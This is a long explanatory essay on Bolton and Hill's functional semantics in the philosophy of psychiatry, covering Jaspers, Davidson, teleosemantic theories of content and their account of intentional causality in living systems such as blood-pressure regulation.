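# Functional semantics as an account of meaning, representation and mental disorder

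## Reasons, causes and the problem of meaning in psychiatry

Functional semantics is the view that a state of a brain or an organism has meaning because of its role in regulating how the organism deals with its environment. The psychologist Derek Bolton and the psychiatrist Jonathan Hill set it out in *Mind, Meaning and Mental Disorder*, published in 1996 and later revised for a second edition. They wanted a theory of meaning because psychiatrists have two quite different ways of explaining what their patients do, and the two are hard to reconcile.

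Suppose a woman has stopped leaving her flat, eats only from tins and keeps the windows shut through the summer. When her doctor asks why, she answers that the neighbours are poisoning her. Her conduct is sensible given that belief and an ordinary wish to stay alive. But the doctor may also suspect that something has gone wrong in her brain. The problem could be abnormal firing in the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger on which antipsychotic drugs act. Or it could be a fault in a "Suspicion System" that evolved to detect threats from other people, a hypothesis of Gold and Gold that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (2010) reports.

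Neither explanation can replace the other. Her reasons explain the tins and the shut windows, but not why she came to believe such a thing. Dopamine might explain why she is in a state in which strange beliefs form, but not why her belief is about neighbours or poison. Christopher Frith made a similar complaint in 1992, in a passage that Hoerl quotes in *Jaspers on explaining and understanding in psychiatry* (2013). Frith argued that even if abnormal dopamine neurons are associated with the delusion that one's thoughts are alien, we learn nothing about the nature of the delusion by saying so.

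The same doubt can arise where nobody is deluded. *This way madness lies* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the philosopher Bill Fulford's review of Bolton and Hill, describes a school dinner lady who killed herself after months of looking after a severely depressed son, though she had seemed to be coping well. Fulford asked whether one should look for a broken brain or a broken life.

### Jaspers's division

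Psychiatry usually calls the two explanations understanding and explaining, terms that come from Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher whose *General Psychopathology* first appeared in 1913. In understanding, the psychiatrist imagines being in the patient's situation and grasps "how one psychic event emerges from another", as when people under attack grow angry or a betrayed lover grows jealous. In explaining, as in the natural sciences, the psychiatrist observes many cases, finds that certain phenomena regularly occur together, and formulates a causal rule.

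Jaspers thought that a single case could be enough for us to understand a connection, and that statistics could not overturn that understanding. Suicides peak in spring, yet it is easy to understand how the gloom of autumn might lead someone to suicide. As Hoerl recounts, Jaspers held that this connection may still hold in an actual case. But he did not think that a connection must be real because it is intelligible. Nietzsche's story of how weakness and suffering gave rise to a religion of redemption is convincing, but it could still be false as an account of how Christianity began.

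Jaspers took the distinction largely from Wilhelm Dilthey, who had used it to separate history and the other human sciences from physics. Gough (2023), in *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*, examines the arguments that Dilthey and his allies gave and finds that none of them carries over to psychiatry. Historians may care about events that happen only once, but psychiatrists also want to know how people in general become depressed. Psychiatrists are also trying to help people who are suffering, whereas historians may be after humane insight. On Gough's reading, Jaspers adopted the distinction for his own reasons. He wanted a disciplined way of learning from empathy, and he wanted to keep biology from taking over the whole of psychiatry. The distinction let him do that without first settling how mind and brain are related.

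The drawback was that this divided a single patient's mental life between reasons and causes. Jaspers held that delusions are by definition beyond understanding. However much a psychiatrist knew about a person's life, it would not show why she believes that she is dead, or that an impostor has replaced her husband. He therefore left delusions to the biologists. In the case of the woman in her flat, she has a reason for staying indoors, but her belief about the neighbours calls for a cause.

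Later psychiatrists and psychotherapists tended to take one side or the other. By the 1960s critics were accusing medical psychiatry of stripping madness of its meaning, while others dismissed psychoanalysis, which championed meaning, as unscientific. The medical side now prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the psychiatrist Samuel Guze's view that psychopathology shows "disturbed function within a part of the body", namely the brain, but it also describes philosophers who see disorder as a failure in a person's reason-guided engagement with the world.

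Jaspers's division between understanding meaningful connections and explaining causes is hard to maintain. Adolf Grünbaum objected that if a meaningful connection is not causal, then understanding a patient may only be noticing that two of her experiences share a theme, which doesn't explain why she is ill. Hoerl takes up this objection and adds that Jaspers's own words for meaningful connections, such as "emerge" and "reacting", are hard to read as anything but causal. Hoerl defends Jaspers by treating understanding as a grasp of causation in the single case, and explaining as knowledge of causal generalisations. Ghaemi treats the two as extremes of one spectrum of knowledge. On either reading, meaning and cause no longer exclude each other, and the remaining question is how something's meaning could affect what happens.

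### From stimulus and response to information

Psychologists arrived at the same puzzle in a different way. Behaviourists such as John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner, whose approach dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, tried to explain behaviour by stimuli, responses and the history of reward that links them, without appeal to inner states. They had trouble explaining flexible, goal-directed behaviour. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food in it. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and within a day or two these rats were making as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. Reward could not have taught them each correct turn during the first ten days, because they had received none. The rats had learned the layout of the maze, and they used that knowledge once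 there was food to reach.

The point is even clearer with people. Tap water and a cake from next door have almost no physical properties in common, but the woman avoids both because she thinks they are ways of poisoning her. When she hears a knock, she goes to the door if she thinks it is her sister, but she goes into the back room if she thinks the same knock is the neighbour's. An observer who knew only the physical stimuli could not predict what she would do.

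From the 1950s on, cognitive psychologists explained such behaviour by inner states that carry information about the environment and guide action accordingly. The digital computer made this kind of explanation respectable because it was obviously a physical machine whose behaviour depended on the information stored in it. Clinicians followed, and in cognitive behaviour therapy they treat a patient's beliefs as part of what causes her distress and try to change them. According to Bolton and Hill, whether one needs to talk about information depends on what one wants to predict. Without it, one can still predict "physical movements of the body", a phrase of theirs that Tim Thornton quotes in *Re/Mis-reading Bolton and Hill* (2011), but not goal-directed dealings with the environment.

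Saying that an inner state carries information does not explain what makes it mean one thing rather than another. Banner and Thornton (2007), in *The new philosophy of psychiatry*, complain that "information" sometimes refers to patterns of neural transmission and sometimes to the content of a thought, and that Bolton and Hill themselves shift between the two senses.

### Reasons as causes

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers, under Wittgenstein's influence, held that a person's reason makes sense of her action but is not its cause. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions, but argued that they are also causes. His argument relies on the difference between having a reason and acting because of it. Suppose that the woman also finds her street ugly and would rather not walk down it. She then has two reasons for staying in, and either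 would make sense of it. Yet she may be staying in because she fears poison and not because she dislikes the street. The natural explanation is that only the fear caused her to stay in.

The thesis was widely accepted, but it left a difficulty. Davidson also held that every causal relation is covered by a strict law and, in a 1970 paper, that strict laws involve only physical properties. No strict law links believing in poisoners with shutting windows, since people with that belief act in many different ways. So the woman's belief can cause her to stay in only because it is also an event in her brain, with electrical and chemical properties that fall under strict laws. The fact that the belief is about poison then seems to make no causal difference. Fred Dretske expressed this worry in 1990, in a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*: the fact that events mean what they do "won't help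 explain why they do what they do".

Davidson denied that this follows from his view, and Bolton and Hill reject the assumption that all causation is by physical law. For Thornton, the problem is now how reasons can be causes, rather than whether they are.

### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a state is what it represents. If someone sees stripes in the long grass and takes fright, the content of her state might be that there is a tiger here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* counts as content whatever a person says, believes, desires or hopes for, so two people can share a content while one dreads it and the other longs for it. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, here some pattern of firing in the frightened person's brain. Unlike the firing, the content has no location or rate, but it can be true or false. In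 these terms, Davidson's difficulty is that the vehicle seems to do all the causing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes intentionality as aboutness, in the sense that a thought of a piano is about a piano. It has nothing special to do with intending. The woman's fear is directed at her neighbours, but she does not fear them on purpose. Intentionality is also a strange relation because its object need not exist. A person can only trip over a stone that is there, but people often think about things that do not exist, as the woman does when she thinks about the poison.

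A state misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are. The woman, for example, believes that the soup is poisoned when it is not.

Any theory of content has to allow for false beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends both on the weather and on its being a belief that today is sunny. A belief can therefore be false only if it keeps its content when the world doesn't match it. The crudest causal theory, on which a state means whatever causes it, doesn't allow this. If a striped shadow sets off an alarm state in a deer that tigers usually set off, the theory counts the shadow among the things the state means, so the deer makes no mistake when it runs. Applied to psychiatry, the theory would rule out delusions altogether, because the woman's belief would be about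 whatever produced it, including dopamine.

A mistake also requires a standard, and it is not clear where in nature to find one. A planet cannot orbit incorrectly, but a heart can fail to perform its function of pumping blood. In theories that explain content by function, an inner state can likewise perform its function badly, if it has one.

Functional semantics is easy to confuse with functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and others developed in the 1960s. Functionalism holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, regardless of what it is made of. That might explain why the woman has a belief about poison rather than a wish or a daydream, but functional semantics has to explain why the belief is about poison. The two also use the word "function" differently. Functionalists can rely on causal roles that involve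 no standard of success, whereas Bolton and Hill need functions that a state can fail to perform. Functional grammar, a school of linguistics that owes much to Michael Halliday, is less closely related. It studies how the grammar of a language serves its speakers' purposes and does not address what gives a brain state its content.

### Bolton, Hill and the plan of their book

Bolton wrote his doctorate on Wittgenstein and then trained as a clinical psychologist. By 1996, after lecturing in philosophy at King's College London, he was head of clinical psychology at the Institute of Psychiatry, and Hill was professor of psychiatry at Liverpool. Bolton later told Aftab (2019), in *Skepticism of the Gentle Variety*, that he had never approached the philosophy of psychiatry with Wittgenstein in mind, but that he had kept an emphasis on action. He said he felt at home with the American diagnostic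 manual's conception of mental disorder because it was based on impairments in what people can do rather than on, for example, false beliefs.

The second edition of *Mind, Meaning and Mental Disorder* (Oxford University Press, 2004) has nine chapters. Bolton and Hill begin by observing that people predict one another well by talking of beliefs and wishes, and take that success as evidence that such states cause behaviour. The brain also causes behaviour, and they reconcile the two explanations with the encoding thesis, which says that the brain encodes the meaning that regulates action. After a chapter on relativity, they present functional semantics, which explains what this meaning consists in by tying content to the guidance of action. They then distinguish causation that involves information and goals, which they find throughout biology, from the causation of colliding billiard balls,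 and trace the former through neurobiology and development. They turn to psychiatry only in the last three chapters, where they explain disorder as a disruption of meaning-guided processes, sometimes by physical damage and sometimes by conflict among the processes themselves. The conditions they discuss include schizophrenia, anxiety and personality disorder.

Reviewers have disagreed about whether this account reduces meaning to the brain. A review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, titled *Mind, Meaning, and Mental Disorder*, took the book to conclude that only brain processes are genuinely causal. Banner and Thornton read the book as arguing that meanings are causes and do not reduce to anything more basic, and another review, *Mind, meaning and cause*, also calls the position non-reductionist. The non-reductionist reading is better because it fits the passages that Thornton quotes,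 and because Bolton, discussing a later book with Aftab, said that causation within the psychological domain may well be irreducible to causation among neurons. The encoding thesis is hard to reconcile with this reading, since it seems to put meaning in the brain, and Thornton has wondered whether the book is better read without it.

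## What functional semantics says

Bolton and Hill need a theory of content on which a state can be wrong about the world and still affect what the organism does. They reject two well-known theories that were available when they wrote. One explains a state's content by what causes the state, and the other treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols inside the head. Bolton and Hill look instead at the behaviour a state produces and the circumstances in which that behaviour would be appropriate.

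### Causes and symbols

Their main target among causal theorists is the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Philosophers call the problem of the deer and the striped shadow the disjunction problem, because on the crudest causal theory the deer's alarm means "tiger or shadow or something else". The causes need not resemble each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an inner symbol that both dogs and blows to the head produce. Fodor proposed a solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. His idea is roughly that shadows set off the alarm only because tigers do, whereas tigers would set it off even if shadows did not.

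Bolton and Hill object more generally to Fodor's attempt to explain content without mentioning meaning, goals or standards. As Thornton summarises them in *Re/Mis-reading Bolton and Hill*, they think that anyone who attempts this has already accepted the split between reasons and causes, and is trying to mend it by showing that one is really a case of the other. They agree that inner states have causes in the environment and effects on it, but they hold that "informational content is relative to functional systems". The same cause can therefore mean different things to different systems, and studying the cause alone would not reveal which meaning it had. For example, extra carbon dioxide in the air sends a mosquito upwind towards something to bite, while extra carbon dioxide in a person's blood makes her breathe faster.

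Fodor was also the best-known defender of the symbol theory, which is called the language of thought hypothesis. It holds that thoughts are sentences in an inner code, and that the brain gets from one to the next by responding to their syntax, which is the shapes and order of the symbols. Computers work this way. The hypothesis explains how a physical device could get from "all tigers bite" and "this is a tiger" to "this bites" without any part of it understanding the words. It doesn't explain why one of the symbols is about tigers.

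Suppose a program's only rule is to output the string R when it receives the string T. One programmer may use T for "tiger" and R for "run", and another may use T for "train" and R for "ring the bell", but the program is the same. Bolton and Hill turn this sort of worry into a question one can ask about any model of how the brain encodes information: "In what sense is there anything semantic here?" They answer that meaning requires the regulation of action, either in addition to symbol manipulation or instead of it.

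Adding interaction with the environment to a symbol-processing program would be like wiring the program to a sensor on a railway track and a bell at a level crossing. The program still uses symbols, but the symbol T now has something to do with trains. Replacing the symbols with interaction would be like fitting a lever that the train's wheels press down to ring the bell. Bolton and Hill therefore don't have to decide whether the brain contains anything like sentences, because any such sentences would not be what gives its states meaning. The crossing is only a rough illustration, since the bell does one thing and serves the engineers' goal, whereas Bolton and Hill are thinking of flexible dealings with the environment in pursuit of a goal.

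The philosopher John Searle had made a similar complaint about computers in 1980 but drew a different conclusion. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) distinguishes the meaning of marks on a page, which someone has to read, from the meaning of brain states, which no one has to translate. On Searle's view, as Block describes it, the meaning of brain states comes from the brain's causal powers, and a theory of meaning can add nothing. Bolton and Hill think such a theory can add a good deal, because one can study what a state contributes to behaviour.

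### Wittgenstein's builders

Bolton and Hill take this approach from the later Wittgenstein. Near the start of his *Philosophical Investigations*, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings him one. We explain what "slab" means in this tiny language by describing what the two men do with the word. A picture of a slab in the assistant's mind would not explain it, because he could have the picture and still misunderstand the order and fetch a beam. Bolton and Hill extend this idea from words to brain states. A static inner item, whether a picture or a string of symbols, means nothing until something acts on it, and its meaning lies in how it guides that action.

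Wittgenstein's point may not extend so far. Peter Hacker, one of his leading interpreters, argued that concepts such as meaning and correctness belong to what people do with language, so applying them to a part of an organism is at best a metaphor. Bolton (2021), in *The Biopsychosocial Model of Health and Disease*, replies that organisms were sending signals, giving instructions and fetching building materials long before people did so on building sites. He describes this as a change from seeing meaning as a true or false picture of reality to seeing it as "communication, command and action".

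The reply works only if regulation is what matters in the builders' case. Hacker could grant that a cell fetches and carries and still point out that the assistant, unlike the cell, can be corrected, ask which slab, and teach the game to his son. Bolton and Gillett (2019) come closest to answering this objection in *The Biopsychosocial Model 40 Years On*. They note that Wittgenstein tied following a rule to agreement in what people do, and they suggest that natural selection produces a similar agreement between biological systems that regulate each other. The idea is promising, but they state it in a sentence or two and don't argue for it.

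Bolton's emphasis has also shifted since the first book. He and Gillett deliberately put regulation ahead of information, partly to avoid philosophers' objections to finding information in cells. He writes that one can observe a process starting or stopping, but cannot see information flow. He adds that much of what biologists now call information is closer to instruction, and that an instruction is neither true nor false, though it can lead to the wrong result or come from the wrong source. The original theory also has to explain beliefs, which can be false, like the woman's belief that her neighbours are poisoning her.

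### Two versions of functional semantics

Bolton and Hill distinguish two ways of tying content to function. Causal-functional semantics defines content by the system's input. A state is about whatever triggers it in normal conditions, meaning the conditions the system evolved to work in, and it is correct when it arises in that way. This improves on the crude causal theory because a shadow that happens to trigger the deer's alarm at dusk does not become part of what the alarm means. The alarm is about tigers because the deer's visual system evolved to respond to them.

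In behavioural-functional semantics, a state is about the condition that would make the behaviour it produces appropriate. Bolton and Hill adopt this version, which they credit to Colin McGinn (1989) and David Papineau (1993). They credit the causal version to Ruth Millikan's 1984 book.

For Bolton and Hill, the deciding case is content they call "highly processed", such as dangerous, edible, beautiful or democratic. This content, they write, "frankly exceeds the characteristics of its environmental causes". Oysters, bread and blackberries look and smell little alike, but all are edible because people can eat them and live. The same eucalyptus leaves are edible for a koala but not for a person. To find out what "edible" means, one has to look at what an animal does with the things it classes as edible or, in their phrase, at what the system "makes of" its input.

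A defender of the causal version can reply that the alarm evolved to respond to danger, and that stripes are just how the deer detects it. Danger would then be the normal trigger, and no content would go beyond its cause. But she has to explain why the deer's visual system evolved to respond to danger and not to stripes, since the two occurred together. The obvious explanation is that running from dangerous things kept deer alive, while running from harmless striped things did not. That explanation depends on what the deer does, so she is relying on the output again. The argument favours Bolton and Hill, at least for the contents "dangerous" and "edible".

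Functional semantics is less convincing for the word "democratic". Deer run from danger, but people have no single response to democratic elections. A voter who thinks an election was democratic may accept the result, argue against a recount or do nothing. The abstract of *Mind, meaning and cause* accepts the idea of meaning as action but raises questions about how well the theory applies to psychological phenomena, and abstract concepts are a natural place to raise them.

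Millikan separates the producer of a sign from its consumer, the creature or mechanism that uses it, and holds that the consumer determines the content. Her account therefore does not really belong on the causal side. In a chapter called *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies her terms to monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys run into the trees on hearing one call, look up on hearing another, and look down on hearing a third. The first call is true when there is a leopard about, because that is when running into a tree helps a monkey to survive.

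This is very nearly Bolton and Hill's own view. They may have labelled Millikan's theory "causal-functional" because she relies heavily on "Normal" conditions, with a capital N. But by these she means the conditions that explain how a sign's consumers performed their functions in the past, which need not be the conditions that usually cause the sign. Karen Neander's later theory, which ties the content of a perceptual state to what the system has the function of responding to, fits the causal label much better. So Bolton and Hill do disagree with causal-functional semantics, but Millikan mostly agrees with them.

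### What counts as a mistake

Bolton and Hill state their version for a system that receives signals and acts on them. Slightly reworded, it comes to this:

- A system reads a signal P as a sign of condition C if P makes it respond in a way that is appropriate when C holds.
- It reads P correctly if it reads P as a sign of C and P does come from C.
- It makes a mistake if it reads P as a sign of one condition, C1, although P comes from a different condition, C2.

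To read P as a sign of C is just to respond to P in the way that suits C, so there need not be anyone inside the system looking at P. The first line must also define reading, not correct reading. A deer that runs from a shadow is responding in a way that suits a tiger. If that were enough for a correct reading, the deer would be right, and the theory would again make error impossible.

The cause of the signal reappears in the second and third lines, but only to determine whether the system has got it right. The system's response determines what the signal means, whereas in the crude causal theory the cause did. A signal therefore carries no content by itself. In Block's example, people in Chicago might read as an H the same handwritten marks that people in Edinburgh read as an A. Bolton and Hill hold that the same is true of nerve impulses, and that carrying information is a property of the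 whole system that responds to them.

Bolton and Hill give a parallel account of inner states. A state has the content that C if, other things being equal, it causes behaviour appropriate to C. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. Suppose that the shadow frightens the deer while a real tiger lies unseen behind a tree. The deer has misread the signal, which came from the shadow, yet the content of its state, that there is a tiger here, is true. A mistake as Bolton and Hill define it is therefore slightly different from a falsehood, and closer to a fault in how the deer got its information.

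The most important term in this account is "appropriate". Bolton and Hill say that which behaviour is appropriate depends on the system's other information-carrying states and on what it is trying to achieve.

Other states matter because a belief "in isolation" prompts no particular action. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella if she knows where it is and thinks it works. Goals matter just as much. Another person with the same belief may carry his seedlings into the garden because he has been waiting for rain all week. Since the same belief can lead to such different actions, nobody can identify a belief's content from a single piece of behaviour.

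The woman who thinks her neighbours are poisoning her shows how this difficulty can be overcome in practice. She pushes away a bowl of soup, which would be appropriate if the soup were poisoned and she wanted to live, or if it were wholesome and she wanted to starve. But she eats from tins, and somebody who wanted to starve would not. Her doctor works out her beliefs and desires together from many such actions, and rules out the combinations that don't fit. Bolton and Hill accept that beliefs are connected in this way, and compare a person's beliefs to a theory.

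The definition therefore explains one content in terms of other contents and goals. That would be a serious flaw in Fodor's project, since he wanted to explain meaning in terms of things that have none. It is less of a problem for Bolton and Hill, who never promised to do so.

The appeal to what a system is trying to achieve needs more care, because a blood vessel or a frightened deer has no plan in mind. Bolton and Hill answer that functional systems "essentially invoke norms of function", meaning that one cannot describe such a system without saying what it is supposed to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories of content share the strategy of deriving the standards for thoughts from the standards for functions, and they regard the standards for functions as plain description, with no "ought" in them. Bolton and Hill mostly appeal to evolution to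 explain the functions themselves, although some critics object that "design" and "trying" assume the very directedness that the theory is meant to explain.

### A tiger in the grass

Suppose a deer is grazing near long grass when a pattern of stripes reaches its eye. The deer has a warning system whose function is to get it away from predators, and the stripes are the signal P.

In the simplest case, a deer sees the stripes of a tiger in the grass. The stripes put its brain into a state of alarm, which makes the deer run. Running is an appropriate response to a tiger, so the deer has read the stripes as a sign of one. They did come from a tiger, so it has read them correctly.

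On another evening, low sun shining through reeds throws the same pattern. The deer goes into the same state and runs just as fast. The content has not changed, because running is still the right response to a tiger, but this time the signal came from reeds, so the deer has made a mistake.

The warning system may still be working properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deer loses one unit of energy and grazing by running away, and a thousand units by failing to run from a tiger. If the chance of a tiger is *p*, the deer loses 1000*p* units on average by staying put, so it does better to run whenever *p* is above one in a thousand. If such stripes come from a tiger one time in a hundred, the deer should run every time it sees them, even though ninety-nine in a hundred alarms will be false.

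So even a long run of mistakes does not show that anything is broken. The example also shows why we can't identify the alarm's content with its most frequent cause. Reeds set it off most often, but it is about tigers because tigers are what make running worthwhile.

The deer can also err in the other direction, by continuing to graze when a tiger is there and its stripes reach the deer's eye. Grazing is appropriate when there is nothing in the grass except wind. If continuing to graze is the deer's response to the stripes, it has mistaken a sign of a tiger for a sign of something harmless.

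A deer that keeps eating grass near a tiger may have misread a signal, but there are other explanations. The tiger might have been downwind and completely hidden, in which case no signal arrived and the deer was ignorant rather than wrong. Or light from the stripes might have reached the deer's eye, but a diseased optic nerve stopped the signal there. Then part of the deer has failed in its function, but the deer still hasn't misread anything. An observer sees a deer eating grass in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened between the eye and the legs, so a theory that defines content by behaviour still needs some account of what happens inside the animal.

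It is also doubtful that the deer's alarm is about tigers in particular, since running is just as appropriate a response to a leopard. If the deer responds to both in exactly the same way, the definition gives no reason to prefer "there is a tiger here" to "there is a predator here", or perhaps even to "there is danger here". The monkeys have three different responses, so their calls can have three different contents. A person who sees a tiger can ring the zoo, which would not be an appropriate response to a wild boar. On this theory, an animal's contents can be only as fine-grained as the differences they can make to what it does.

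### What the brain encodes

Bolton and Hill say that in human beings and other animals with brains, the information guiding behaviour is "stored (in some code) within the agent". This encoding thesis lets them treat both beliefs and the brain as causes of behaviour. They mean it literally, and hold that the information is stored in neural states and networks.

Bolton and Hill deny that the encoding has to be linguistic, although "code" suggests a language. We need words to specify what a state is about, but the state need not be made of words or of anything like them. An observer uses the word "tiger" to describe the deer's alarm, though the deer has no such word. Bolton and Hill point out that people readily ascribe beliefs to animals and to children who cannot yet talk. This example will not persuade somebody who regards those ascriptions as loose talk. The distinction between a state and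 the words used to describe it is still sound, since a geologist can describe a rock in sentences without supposing that the rock contains sentences.

The brain, then, encodes meaning by having states that guide action in accordance with norms, not by containing inner sentences. Bolton and Gillett later described a code in general as a mechanism that makes things happen in whatever receives it. They also described codes as arbitrary, because different physical forms can carry the same information. Another species might register tigers with a quite different pattern of neural firing, but that pattern would encode the same thing if it did the same job in the same sort of life.

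In his review for Times Higher Education, Fulford explained the thesis by comparing information-carrying states to a computer program. The comparison leaves out the link to action that Bolton and Hill insist on, since a program on its own only manipulates symbols. Likewise, if a scientist reproduced the firing pattern of the deer's alarm in a dish of neurons connected to nothing, the pattern would regulate no action, so by Bolton and Hill's definition it would not be about tigers or anything else.

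Block distinguishes narrow meaning, which depends only on what is in a person's head, from wide meaning, which also depends on the particular things she refers to. Two patients who each say "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion in the narrow sense. Block also imagines two teenagers on different planets who are identical particle for particle. Each believes that Michael Jackson struts, but each has a different Michael Jackson in mind, so their beliefs differ in wide meaning.

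If the woman in her flat had a double of this kind, each would shut her windows against her own neighbours, which would be appropriate only if those neighbours were poisoners. By Bolton and Hill's test, the two women's beliefs would differ in content even though their brains matched exactly. A psychiatrist might still want Block's narrow meaning to describe what the women have in common, and Bolton and Hill's definition does not supply it directly.

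The case also limits what the encoding thesis can mean. If two matching brains can differ in content, then a brain alone does not contain the meaning of its states. It contains a vehicle, which has content because of the life the whole animal leads. Read this way, the thesis fits well with the rest of the theory, though it is more modest than the phrase "encoded in the brain" suggests. Banner and Thornton doubt that Bolton and Hill can adopt even this modest reading, because Bolton and Hill claim to follow Wittgenstein, who rejected inner vehicles of content.

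### Dennett's intentional stance

In some ways the theory resembles that of Daniel Dennett, author of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One could in principle calculate a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or work it out from the program, assuming the machine runs as designed. Most opponents instead assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and work out its best move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. Bolton and Hill agree with him that it is often indispensable, and that someone who gives it up for one of the other two may lose the ability to predict what interests her.

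Bolton and Hill read Dennett as confining the intentional stance to rational systems, whereas they find intentionality in organisms a long way down the evolutionary scale. The contrast is less sharp than they make it, since Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. They do differ in the standard they apply. Dennett asks what a system ought to do if it is rational, while Bolton and Hill ask what it does when it is functioning normally. Their standard can therefore apply to a liver, which can function normally even though it makes little sense to call it rational.

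That difference matters most when people behave irrationally. A man with a phobia says sincerely that the spider in the bath is harmless, then runs out of the room. Someone who expects him to act rationally on his stated belief will predict that he stays. In such cases, Dennett usually advises dropping to a lower stance and looking for a fault in the design. Bolton and Hill think that beliefs and other contentful states can still be used to predict what the man will do. Running away is appropriate to danger, so some state in him represents the spider as dangerous, whatever he says. On that basis, one can predict that he will also check the bath tomorrow.

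Bolton and Hill also want contents to be more real than they think Dennett allows. They take him to be an anti-realist who treats ascribing a belief chiefly as a useful way of making predictions. Dennett resisted this description, and in "Real Patterns" (1991) he argued that beliefs are genuine patterns in behaviour which an observer can miss. Bolton and Hill still go further, holding that a state inside the man carries the content and helps to make him run. Much of their realism therefore depends on the encoding thesis. Thornton suggests that one might read the book without that thesis, which would bring them much closer to Dennett unless their account of causation could support the realism by itself.

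## Two kinds of causality in living systems

Bolton and Hill distinguish two kinds of causality. General physical law covers non-intentional causality, such as that of a falling stone, and nothing in it can go right or wrong. Intentional causality can be explained only by mentioning information, goals and norms of function. They find it throughout biology, so it includes a patient's fear of poison, the normal working of her dopamine neurons and the beating of her heart. Their distinction replaces Jaspers's division between reasons and causes, which separated the patient's fear from her dopamine neurons.

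J. A. den Boer, who reviewed the second edition for the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Psychiatrie*, illustrates the contrast by comparing a falling apple with a bereavement. An apple falls when its twig can no longer hold it, and physics explains the fall completely. When a person loses someone close, the loss can activate her hypothalamus, pituitary and adrenal glands, which control stress hormones, and this makes depression more likely if she was already vulnerable to it. The laws of chemistry apply to the hormones, but none of them connects the hormones with a loss, because the hormonal response depends on what the loss means to her.

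Eavy (2004) rejects Bolton and Hill's theory in a doctoral thesis, *Construing Disordered Minds as Disordered Brains*. Eavy takes their non-intentional causality to be little more than the traditional picture that goes back to Hume, in which one event follows another according to a law. Bolton and Hill hold that intentional causality has fifteen marks and that non-intentional causality has none of them. They explain the marks using the control of heart rate and blood pressure.

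### How the body controls its blood pressure

When someone gets out of bed, gravity draws blood into her legs and the pressure in the arteries of her neck drops. The walls of those arteries contain baroreceptors, nerve endings that fire faster the more the wall stretches. Lower pressure stretches the wall less, so the baroreceptors fire more slowly. When this slower signal reaches the brainstem, the brainstem sends more impulses along the nerves that speed up the heart and tighten the muscle around the small arteries, and fewer along the nerve that slows the heart. The pressure recovers within seconds. If the adjustment comes too late, she feels faint.

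One can describe each stage physically. Den Boer mentions the sensitivity of the receptors, the electrical impulses, the pumps that move sodium and potassium across nerve membranes, and the activity of neurons in the brainstem. None of these descriptions by itself explains why the body regulates blood pressure. An explanation must add that the body can survive only within a certain range of pressures, and that the whole circuit works to keep the pressure in that range.

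### The fifteen marks

Four of the marks concern norms. The system has a normal way of functioning, so an observer can identify incorrect or inappropriate responses. To do that, she has to specify the system's goals, its purpose and its range of function, which determines "what matters to the system". Here the goal is a blood pressure within the right range, and the purpose is presumably to keep blood flowing to the brain and other organs. The right range depends on what the person is doing. A pressure that would worry a doctor in someone sitting down is normal in someone running, so a pressure reading alone can't show whether the system is working well.

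The system also contains directed information, in that the firing of the baroreceptors is about blood pressure. Bolton and Hill call the system's response an action, meaning behaviour that depends on what the information implies. Slow firing implies low pressure, which requires a faster heart rate. This is a broad use of "action", since the response involves no decision, but it lets Bolton and Hill describe hearts and people in the same terms.

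Intentional causes act only through specialised receptors. Gravity pulls on the whole body whether or not anything detects it, but falling blood pressure triggers the reflex that speeds up the heart only because baroreceptors respond to it. If a surgeon cut the baroreceptors' nerves, the same fall in pressure would no longer trigger the reflex. Bolton and Hill also require the system to detect differences in key features and to respond to them selectively and accurately. Baroreceptors, for example, respond to stretch, especially to changes in it, but not to the colour of the blood.

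A receptor is useless without a rule for responding to it, which here is roughly that the heart should speed up when the firing slows. Bolton and Hill add that such rules are conventional, that biology can wire them in, and that the parts of the system agree about what a given physical state signifies. Baroreceptors fire faster when they stretch, but they could have fired more slowly if the brainstem had followed the opposite rule, much as cars can keep to the left or the right as long as they all do the same. If only the receptors or only the brainstem changed, the body would raise its blood pressure whenever it was already too high. "Agreement" here means only that the signal and the response match, which natural selection can bring about without any deliberate agreement.

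It follows that one cannot tell what a state is about from its physical condition alone, and Bolton and Hill count this as a further mark. The same train of impulses would be about light if it travelled along the optic nerve. The content can change even in a single nerve. When someone's blood pressure stays high for a long time, the baroreceptors reset, so that a firing rate that used to accompany normal pressure now accompanies raised pressure.

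Energy equations do not specify how a nerve impulse regulates the heartbeat. Fulford's review for Times Higher Education gives the example of one billiard ball hitting another as ordinary causation, in which the second ball gains energy that the first one loses. But a nerve impulse supplies almost none of the energy of a heartbeat. The heart muscle has its own fuel, and the impulse only affects when the muscle burns it.

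The last mark is that the system can make mistakes and be deceived, neither of which is possible with gravity. Doctors exploit this when they treat certain racing hearts by massaging the side of the neck. The massage stretches the baroreceptors, which fire as they would if blood pressure had risen, and the brainstem slows the heart. This is a mistake by Bolton and Hill's definition, because the system responds to the firing as a sign of high blood pressure when a doctor's hand caused it. In some susceptible people a tight collar has the same effect, and they faint.

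These fifteen tests overlap, and some are much weaker than others. Selectivity is a weak one, because a growing salt crystal takes up some ions and leaves out others, but nobody thinks it carries information. The strongest test of intentional causality is whether a system can be in error, which is possible only if the system has a norm of function.

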